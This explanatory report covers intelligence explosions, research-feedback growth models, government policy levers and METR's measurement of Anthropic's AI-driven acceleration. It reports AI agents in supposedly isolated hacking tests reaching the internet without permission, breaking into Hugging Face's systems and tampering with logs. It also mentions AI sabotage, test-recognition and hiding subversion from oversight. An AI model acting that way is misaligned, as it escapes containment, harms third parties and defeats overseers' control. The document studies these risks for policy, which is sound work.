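# How governments could shape an intelligence explosion, and how the question is researched

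## What an intelligence explosion is and why governments are concerned with it

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that occurs when AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. The improved systems do that work faster or better than their predecessors, so the next improvement may come sooner. Governments are concerned because the companies that build the most capable systems already hand much of their own research and engineering to those systems, and because an acceleration, if one came, might finish in less time than a legislature needs to pass a law.

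### Good's argument and the present definition

Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that machines, once they could think, would probably soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. Muehlhauser (2012), who gathers early statements of this kind, finds the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 1959 text by the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, then described the steps. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which he thought was the main problem. A machine on the level of a baby would cost many times as much, and one on the level of the baby Newton only slightly more than that. People would educate this machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. Science would then advance faster than it ever had. Good guessed that all this would happen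 in 1978. He wanted only one such machine to exist eventually, under the control of the United Nations, because rival machines might come into conflict.

The best-known version came three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which began with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

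The argument has a gap, because a machine that can design a better machine may not do so quickly, and the next improvement may be harder to find. Whether the machines' ability would grow faster than the difficulty of improving them is an empirical question that no definition of ultraintelligence can settle. Good partly recognized this in 1962, when he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely.

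*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent definition, based on pace alone. It defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. This doesn't require an ultraintelligent machine, and could begin with systems that are poor at many things but good at AI research. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, two of the companies the warning concerns. The authors admit that nobody yet has a precise test for whether an explosion has started.

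Automated AI research, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion are different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering by which companies build new AI systems. It can be partial, as when a company leaves nearly all its programming to AI while people still choose what to try. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. The process may end in an explosion, raise the speed of progress by some fixed multiple, or fizzle out. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" very broadly, from cases where people still do almost everything to cases where AI does it all. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and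 colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, describes systems that might begin to contribute to their own improvement, which suggests that the process still lies ahead. Ord's usage has the advantage of naming something people can observe today while leaving the outcome open.

An intelligence explosion is only one possible result of recursive self-improvement. If programming takes half the time of a research project and AI reduces that half to nothing, the project goes twice as fast, but it gets no faster until AI also speeds up the other half. Anthropic may be in roughly this position. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, put the company's pace of improvement in October 2026 at about double its earlier rate. At double the pace, two years of progress take one year, which is much slower than an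 explosion, where years of progress would take months.

Whether the process goes further depends partly on what economists call the returns to research effort, or r. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. Limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take time could also slow progress. Chan and colleagues judge from the current evidence that an explosion is possible, but they call that evidence preliminary and in places mixed.

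### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable AI systems of the day. To develop a new model, researchers first test changes to the algorithms, data or training method on small models, because full-size attempts cost too much to repeat often. They keep the changes that seem likely to help at full scale. Research compute is the computing power a company uses for these experiments and for running AI systems that do research, rather than for serving customers.

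The company then begins the main training run, passing an enormous amount of text and other data through a network and adjusting the network's internal numbers until it predicts that data well. In further training, the model attempts problems in areas such as mathematics or programming, and the training process reinforces whatever led to correct answers. A frontier training run can take three months or more.

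An AI company's own staff usually get a finished model first, often before any public release. This use of an AI system inside the company that built it is called internal deployment. It makes a feedback loop possible, because even a model that never reaches a customer can write the code and run the experiments for its successor. It is also the step that outsiders see least. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that most research happens inside the leading companies, so policymakers struggle to get a sense of its pace.

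One proposal for slowing the loop at this step is a waiting period, a fixed time after a company trains a model during which it may not use the model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the end of November that his company would adopt a 14-day waiting period, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

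Progress in AI can come from better software, which includes algorithms, data and code, or from better and more plentiful chips. AI can help with both, but software improvements can speed up further research much sooner. When a company improves a model, it can use the new version for research almost immediately, on the machines it already owns. When AI helps design a better chip, a manufacturer must still produce the chip and someone must install it in a data centre, which takes years. Most current concern is therefore about a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code alone.

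Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems became expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's, a single developer's existing computing power could supply the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. Research would not speed up in proportion, because the AI researchers would duplicate one another's work and compete for the same research compute. Some parts of the software loop are also slow, since a three-month training run takes three months however capable the system that planned it. Developers can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving the same model with further training, but nobody knows how much progress that will allow.

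### The risks and the benefits

The most obvious danger is that AI capabilities grow faster than society can respond. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject a vaccine. In cyber security, attack and defence may be more evenly matched, because both happen largely in software. Ord adds that with bigger jumps between models, society would lose the chance to learn from the moderate harms of moderately powerful systems.

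MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the events of the last hundred years happening in a single decade. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. This is a problem because technology can accelerate while people still think, sleep and hold elections at the usual rate. If everything sped up equally, Kennedy would also think ten times faster and nothing would change. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that advanced AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological development in less than a decade. Chan and colleagues give reasons why the change might be more gradual. AI could surpass people in mathematics or hacking long before it does so generally. Laboratory experiments, supply chains and regulation could also keep new technology from arriving as fast as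 new AI.

Automating AI research could also weaken human control over the systems it produces. This could lead to loss of control, where AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. As staff do less of the work themselves, they have fewer chances to notice faults and gradually lose the skill to recognise them. A misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could then corrupt the systems it helps to build, and those systems might pass the fault on.

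Chan and colleagues also point to a July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on tests of hacking skill, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Agents communicated over an improvised message board, reached the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face's systems and tried to tamper with records of their actions. The incident is good evidence that containment can fail at a leading company. Chan and colleagues further fear that more capable systems could keep themselves running beyond their operators' reach, which at the extreme they connect with human extinction, but the incident is weaker evidence for that.

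The remaining danger comes from people. Courts, rival states, shareholders and opposition parties can restrain a powerful actor only as long as it cannot vastly outwit them. An intelligence explosion would turn small leads into large ones. If AI progress ran at ten times its present pace, a developer three months ahead of its rival would have a lead equivalent to two and a half years at today's pace. A state might turn such a lead into military superiority, and its rivals, anticipating this, might strike or threaten to strike first. Within a country, a small group with secret access to the best systems could use them to influence key decision-makers. Later, a government that had automated its offices would need the cooperation of fewer people to seize or hold power. But rivals copy technology, which can narrow a lead, and some new capabilities favour the defender.

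The potential benefits of an intelligence explosion are as much a part of the case as the risks. It could bring medical cures and new manufacturing methods years or decades earlier than slower progress would. MacAskill and Moorhouse add material abundance and better tools for cooperation and government. Some benefits would arrive later than others, since drugs, for example, would still have to go through trials. But if slowing AI delays a cure by five years, people will die who would otherwise have lived to receive it, and a government that slows AI has to take those deaths into account.

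### Speed and direction

A government can try to change the speed of an intelligence explosion, meaning how quickly capabilities grow, or its direction, meaning which capabilities and safeguards come first and who controls them. Ord lists several restrictions that would affect speed, including a cap on monthly capability gains, mandatory pauses when systems reach certain levels, and bans on particular approaches. Direction matters even if the overall pace stays the same, because protection against misuse could be ready either before or after AI can help design a pathogen. To influence direction, a government could fund safety research, offer prizes for treatments of neglected diseases, or allocate computing power to either kind of work.

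Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, bases his position on the claim that the risks of AI depend heavily on how developers build it and how societies govern it, rather than being a fixed chance of disaster. His company builds AI, so he has an interest in this argument, but that doesn't make it wrong. Governments would still have to deal with developers who choose badly.

A measure meant to change the speed of an intelligence explosion often changes its direction too. A rule that slows one company but not its competitors changes who leads, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse badly drafted powers to hold back every company except one it favours. Measures aimed at direction can also affect speed, since research that makes AI systems easier to supervise may encourage companies to hand them more of the work.

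Neither kind of measure achieves much if the government cannot see what developers are doing. One remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. States also need to check on each other through verification, which covers the technical and organisational means of checking that a state or company keeps to an agreement. Without verification, a country that agreed to slow down would have to trust its rival to do the same.

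### Why timing matters

Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, though they treat the central estimates behind this figure as very uncertain. A parliament that began drafting safeguards when the acceleration became obvious might finish after it was over. They conclude that governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

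Some tasks can wait, because more capable AI may help with them, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think an agreement to share power is feasible only before an intelligence explosion. A party that has already won would have little reason to sign. One objection to acting early is that the explosion may not come, or may not come soon, and Good's failed prediction of 1978 is a reason to be wary of dates. Governments could partly address this objection by creating powers that take effect only when an agreed sign appears, since these impose little burden in the meantime. However, someone would have to be able to recognize the sign, and most of the relevant evidence is held inside the companies.

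As of December 2026, several leading developers report that AI writes most of their new code. People still direct the research, and Sarma and colleagues found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. In the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). The new Congress convenes in January 2027, but President Donald Trump can still veto bills that lack support from both parties, according to National Law Review's *2026 Midterm Election* (2026).

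## How AI speeds up AI research, and which inputs a government can reach

Several recent models of the feedback loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research across a whole economy. In these models, better AI speeds up research by supplying more labour, but each discovery slows it down by leaving harder ones to find. The equation also shows which inputs determine how fast research advances, and a government can influence some of them.

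### The standard model

Let A stand for the level of a company's software. When A doubles, the company needs half as much computing power to get the same result. Let L stand for research labour, whether human or artificial. The model then says

growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) says how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers double the pace of progress. Economists usually expect a lower value, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) says how quickly new ideas become harder to find. At β = 1, the pace halves every time A doubles, unless more researchers join.

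After full automation, L is the number of AI researchers that a company's computing power, C, can run. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so L is proportional to A × C. Putting this into the equation gives

growth rate of A = k × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

with the remaining constant absorbed into k. If λ is larger than β, each improvement raises the pace of the next. If λ is smaller, each improvement lowers it. The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β, so progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues derive the condition this way, leaving out data and the compute needed for experiments. Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but its threshold is also 1.

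The model describes AI researchers becoming more numerous, while most people who worry about an intelligence explosion worry about AI becoming smarter. Ord therefore calls the modelled process a "labour explosion". Ho and Whitfill (2025) remark in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, would arguably change little. Chan and colleagues reach the same equation for smarter systems only by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability gains, an assumption they admit is questionable.

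### A worked example

Suppose λ = 1 and A first doubles six months after full automation. At r = 1.5, each doubling takes 79% as long as the last. The second takes just under five months and the tenth about three weeks. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient and take about 26 months in total. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, and ten take about 148 months.

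If a government halves research compute at the start, in the case where r is 1.5, each doubling takes twice as long, so ten take about 52 months. But each doubling still takes 79% as long as the one before it. The government gains 26 months and then faces the same acceleration. Some policies only delay the curve in this way. To change its shape, a government has to alter r or add a constraint that the equation leaves out, such as a minimum time between one model and the next.

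Halving research compute also gains less time the later a government does it. The first five doublings take about 20 months and the last five about six, so halving compute after the fifth would gain six months, compared with 26 if it were done at the start. The gain also depends on λ. If λ were 0.5, halving compute at the start would lengthen the whole process by about 41% instead of doubling it, because the lost AI researchers would mostly have duplicated others' work.

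### What is known about r

Researchers usually estimate r from past data. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that if algorithm quality has grown faster than the research inputs behind it, the returns look strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of innovation. Ho and Whitfill applied this method to computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They compared growth in the number of published papers, a stand-in for research effort, with estimates of how fast the software had improved. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are very wide, the widest being 0.38 to 2.7, and only the interval for language models is entirely above 1.

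Chan and colleagues base their tenfold speed-up in about 1.5 years on these figures. They average the three fields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes each doubling take 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, nine doublings take 17 months and bring the pace to more than ten times its starting level. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which Ho and Whitfill themselves call unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of λ to β is sound even if the two values aren't. But the timing also depends on the difference between λ and β. With the same ratio and a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

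Counting papers also misses ideas that cross between fields. For example, language models use a technique called residual connections, which was inspired largely by computer vision. Chan and colleagues add that companies' computing power grew quickly throughout the period, so some of the apparent software progress may have come from more compute, which would make estimates of r too high. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make them too low.

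Ho and Whitfill tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022. Each year, software efficiency grew about 3-fold, compute 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. With compute weighted two-thirds and staff one-third, these figures imply an r of about 0.96, very close to the threshold of 1. Forecasts that depend on whether r is above or below 1 therefore deserve little trust.

### Four frictions

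The most contested friction is compute for experiments, which all the AI researchers would have to share. Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case in which extra labour always helps, but helps less when compute stays fixed. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, r falls to a third of its estimated value, from 1.2–1.9 to roughly 0.4–0.6, which is too low to sustain an explosion.

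In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute in AI research. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years, and how far companies shifted towards it indicates how easily one can replace the other. Labour can largely make up for scarce compute only if the measure of this, the elasticity of substitution, is above 1. Their first estimate was 2.58. When they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, the estimate fell to about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

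The data cannot distinguish between the two. Whitfill and Wu had to assume, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two sources may define their categories differently. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

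The key question is whether small experiments can predict what works at full scale. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small models, and AI might learn to do this better. But some algorithms show their value only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, freezing a company's compute would make its capabilities level off however good its research became, whereas in the standard model a freeze only delays progress.

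Even a real bottleneck might not slow progress enough to help. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought examines a formula in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress at most about 30 times faster. At that speed, a year's progress would take about twelve days.

Data is another constraint. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. Developers have partly escaped this limit in mathematics and programming by training models on their own answers, once these have been checked. This method suits AI research well because developers can test whether a change to the code speeds up training. It suits biology less well because the answers may have to come from slow and expensive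 laboratory work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think an acceleration could plausibly begin with "narrow" capabilities, those useful for improving algorithms, and leave much of the economy behind for a time. Governments might then see little sign of the acceleration in economic statistics even when it was well under way inside AI companies.

Tasks that are hard to automate also slow AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by separating efficiency gains, which let the same chips do more of the work AI can already do, from capability gains, which shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. An AI company with efficiency gains alone would soon have plenty of cheap programming, but its senior staff would still have the same backlog of decisions to make.

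Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity (a point at which the model's quantities become infinite) within six years. The result depends on the speed of automation, which nobody can yet predict for the hardest tasks. In the model, research in different sectors is also mutually reinforcing, and higher economic output pays for more research, so the result only indirectly supports the idea that software alone could drive an explosion.

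The last friction is time, especially the months a frontier training run can take. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made training more efficient, so developers might keep shortening their runs. But a company could instead use that efficiency to train a more capable model, without shortening the run. The standard model leaves out such delays. It predicts that an enormous number of researchers would make enormous progress almost at once, even though some experiments have to finish before anyone can design the next. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the existing level of software limits how much a sudden influx of researchers can achieve. His model is more realistic but harder to fit to data.

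### How the process could fizzle or explode

In the worked example with r at 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 29 months. Few if any researchers expect this to happen, and Ord attributes the result to the model's assumption that improvement is continuous. In reality, each AI system has to design, train or modify the next, and he calls the time this takes the generation time. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any period, and capability cannot become infinite however large each step is.

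Ord illustrates this with a thought experiment that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, published in 1985. Suppose that AI takes over the research that doubles the speed of computer chips, and that the first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs on chips that are twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. At that rate, chip speed would grow without limit within four years. But this would require chip factories to keep shortening their construction and production times for ever, which they cannot do.

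Even with a minimum generation time, progress can outpace any exponential curve (one with a constant doubling time) if the steps keep getting larger. Ord sketches a path he finds plausible, in which progress starts at a steady human rate and speeds up as AI shortens the loop. Once the loop can get no shorter, progress continues at a steady but much higher rate, then levels off as it reaches some limit of data, hardware or algorithms. If it levels off early, the result is a fizzle. Even a government that was certain how the path would end would have reason to care about the faster stages before then.

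Governments could change the curve's shape by regulating generation time. Suppose that in the worked example each generation of models doubles A once, and that a rule requires at least three months between generations. The first four doublings would be unaffected. After that, the doubling time would stay at three months instead of falling to three weeks, and ten doublings would take about 36 months. Anthropic's announced 14-day waiting period works on the same principle, but it would have an effect only once the loop had become very short. A developer could respond by making each generation a larger improvement on the last, so a rule about time alone would not guarantee steady progress.

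Ord also warns that a few months of data can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because returns may look strong for a while and then weaken, or the reverse. He suggests that governments require developers to report their generation times.

### Whether today's loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI systems alone could make progress accelerate, with no growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs. The question doesn't depend on full automation. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and they test for it by following one software improvement through a feedback loop. Better software makes models more capable, more capable models increase research effort, and more research effort improves the software again. The acceleration sustains itself if the resulting improvement is larger than the original one.

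One analysis measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Based on past data, tripling software efficiency adds about seven points. The analysis also assumes that returns to research equal 1, meaning that tripling research inputs triples software efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. The loop then sustains itself only if a seven-point gain triples research effort, which requires roughly 15% more effort for each point.

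The actual figure appears to be lower. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. In a survey, the company's staff said AI made them four times as productive. If all of that gain came from the 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, so the true figure would be even further below the threshold. They conclude that today's loop doesn't sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

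However, the margin is thin. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the most recent models may be worth more per point than the early ones. The 15% threshold holds only if the returns to research are exactly 1. If they were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would drop to about 8%, which the survey figure already exceeds. METR found that Anthropic is improving at about double its earlier rate, but this doesn't settle whether the threshold has been crossed, because a company can also speed up by buying chips and hiring people. Chan and colleagues' statement that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold relies on Cunningham and colleagues' work, so it isn't independent confirmation.

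### The inputs within a state's reach

Chips are the most obvious target, because they are physical objects and are needed both to run AI researchers and to test their ideas. A one-off cut in supply would delay progress, while a lasting freeze could change the shape of the progress curve if experiments have to grow with the largest models. A freeze would also weaken two slower feedback loops, in which AI helps design better chips and produce more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50%, against 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that a government that looked only at software would overlook the loops most likely to sustain acceleration.

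A company with a limited number of chips can still expand its research by taking computing power away from customers. It can also quickly change how it uses computing power within research. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Electricity and building permits affect only new data centres, but they can still matter. Local opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues cite from *The Economist*.

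Talent matters most before AI research is fully automated. A visa rule that keeps researchers out of a country slows its companies now, but would do little once AI did the research, except where tasks still needed people. The rule may also send those researchers to a rival country. Data is harder to restrict, because models increasingly generate and check their own training problems. A state has more influence where progress depends on records or laboratories it controls, which gives it some say over which fields advance first.

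Permission to use a new model in research is the input that most directly affects the loop. A fixed delay in granting it matters little while the loop is slow, but more as the loop gets faster. Permission is also the hardest input to police from outside, because a breach may involve nothing more visible than an employee giving a model some work.

| Input | State power that reaches it | Delay or shape |
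|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export licences, purchasing rules, limits on the compute used for research | Delay from a one-off cut; shape if a lasting freeze starves experiments or weakens the chip feedback loops |
| Electricity | Planning permission, grid connections, power-plant licences | Mostly delay, and only for new capacity |
| Talent | Visas, public hiring, security clearances | Delay before full automation; afterwards little, unless some tasks still need people |
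| Data | Copyright and privacy law, access to public records and laboratories | Mostly delay; shape where models cannot generate and check their own data |
| Permission to use new models in research | Safety conditions on internal deployment, waiting periods, caps on capability gains | Shape, by setting a minimum generation time or limiting the size of each step |

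## Measuring how far AI research has been automated

To tell whether an intelligence explosion has begun, a government would need to know how much of the research AI is doing, whether progress is speeding up, and how much of any speed-up is due to AI. An answer to one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A company might hand nearly all its programming to AI and gain little, because experiments still hold up the work. Or its progress might double because it hired good researchers. A government worried about loss of control would also want to know whether staff still understood the work AI did for them.

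### Fourteen indicators

Most public evidence comes from benchmarks, standard sets of test problems, which mainly cover programming. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators that would give a fuller picture. Some measure the extent of automation and others the pace of progress. Several concern the "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking and control the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap, because AI produces more code and experiments than people have time to review. It can also narrow the gap, because AI systems leave detailed logs and can help with reviewing.

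| Indicator | What it could show | Where the data is | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Whether AI could take over research work | Largely public | Tests leak into training data and soon become too easy |
| Trials of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | New trials, which are expensive | Results depend on the tasks and on the people's skill |
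| Planted sabotage | How often a company's checks catch an AI told to sabotage research | Company | An AI may behave differently when nobody has told it to sabotage |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | How much supervision models need | Companies and outside testers | Models may recognise a test and behave better |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Pace of software progress | Public estimates; better data inside companies | Several causes can produce the same gain |
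| Staff surveys | Where AI helps, and whether safety teams gain as much as others | Company | People misjudge their own productivity |
| AI's part in major decisions | AI's influence on training runs, compute allocation and releases | Company; highly sensitive | Staff may understate AI's role |
| Researchers' use of time | A shift from doing the work to directing and reviewing AI | Company, through tracking software | Time differs from effort, and priorities change |
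| Faults in AI-produced work | Whether review keeps up | Company | Reviewers miss faults, and companies define them differently |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether the need for supervision is growing | Company | AI may hide attempts; better detection raises the count |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether fewer people do the work, or AI helps some far more than others | Personnel records; partly public profiles | Hiring also depends on money and strategy |
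| Distribution of compute | A shift towards running AI internally | Company; rough outside estimates | Companies can classify the same use differently |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Replacement of labour by machines | Company accounts | Chip prices and bigger training runs also raise it |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | How much freedom AI has | Company | An employee may approve requests without reading them |

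Of these, the compute needed to reach a fixed score comes closest to the software level, A, in the standard model. If that amount halved in a year, then in six months, then in three, a government would have strong evidence of an explosion. But measuring it precisely may require a company to train models that it has no other use for. The number of researchers is a much weaker signal. As long as some steps still need people, AI makes each researcher more valuable, so a company might keep hiring until shortly before it could do without them, and a government that waited for lay-offs would notice the automation very late.

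The indicators are more useful together. For example, if AI took a larger part in major decisions while faults in its work became more common, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

Companies also have more reason to game an indicator once a policy depends on it. If a high reading triggered a pause, a company could relabel the compute that runs its AI researchers as "testing", or have an employee approve every request without reading it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues already expect companies to leave out weak benchmark results, and staff to have reputational reasons for playing down AI's role in decisions. It would be harder to manipulate accounts, compute records and permission lists all at once.

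For the most sensitive indicators, the paper recommends that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could make it hard to see that one company was accelerating while several others progressed steadily.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed outside measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

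*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces METR's list of the information it could see, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it thought too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of what they could do.

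METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models' scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Given the other evidence as well, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

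Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at about 1.7 in its technical document for a released model, Haiku 5.5, and newer, unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these unreleased models, whose training runs ended between July and October. METR dated models by when most employees could use them, which suits a study of internal deployment better than the release date.

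METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without it would be roughly 1.2 times the old one. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about AI's share, and one of those interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

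The staff's estimates of their own productivity were far higher. In informal Slack polls, where employees voted with emoji, they estimated an average speed-up of about 12 times from the best internal model. A few months earlier, they had estimated about half that with the Mythos 5 model. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and individual productivity is not the same as company progress. One researcher described trying many ideas that people would once have skipped because each took a day or two to program. Those extra experiments still have to wait for compute, and most may not produce useful results.

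Code output is more objective than a poll but has a similar weakness. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, argued from the growth in Anthropic's code that AI plausibly makes the company's researchers more than twice as fast, though he stressed that others at METR disagree. If coding is half the work, speeding up only coding can at most double useful output, so a much larger increase in code suggests that the rest of the work has sped up too. But people also write more code when it takes less effort. One reply to Kwa described testing more product ideas than before and finding good ones about as often.

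### How far the estimate can be trusted

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on how METR placed easy and hard tests on a single scale, because recent models appear to have gained more if the scale spreads hard tests further apart. Under other assumptions the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. So the benchmark data alone cannot rule out an acceleration of only 10%.

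When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the lower figure misleading. At 1.4, with the same 80% share, AI would have raised the pace by only about a third.

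Nostalgebraist raises a different objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI systems doing research, so Anthropic's may have come from the same change in training method a year later.

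METR allows for some of this, since it thought other causes mattered a great deal in late 2025. It also found that the newer internal models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump. But OpenAI's faster pace lasted too, so a lasting change doesn't show that AI caused it. A better test would be whether Anthropic's pace keeps increasing, because a strengthening feedback loop would raise it repeatedly, while a new training method would raise it only once. One year of data isn't enough to tell.

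The ruling on compute is also narrow, because it covers only training. Companies also use compute to run models, and this use may have grown quickly. A model that uses more compute on each test question may score higher without being any better designed. METR had data on how much agents spent on benchmark tasks, so it could check this. In research itself, more compute provides more AI labour. The resulting progress would rightly count as AI's contribution, but it would be weaker evidence that the software loop can sustain itself, because it would depend partly on a growing supply of chips.

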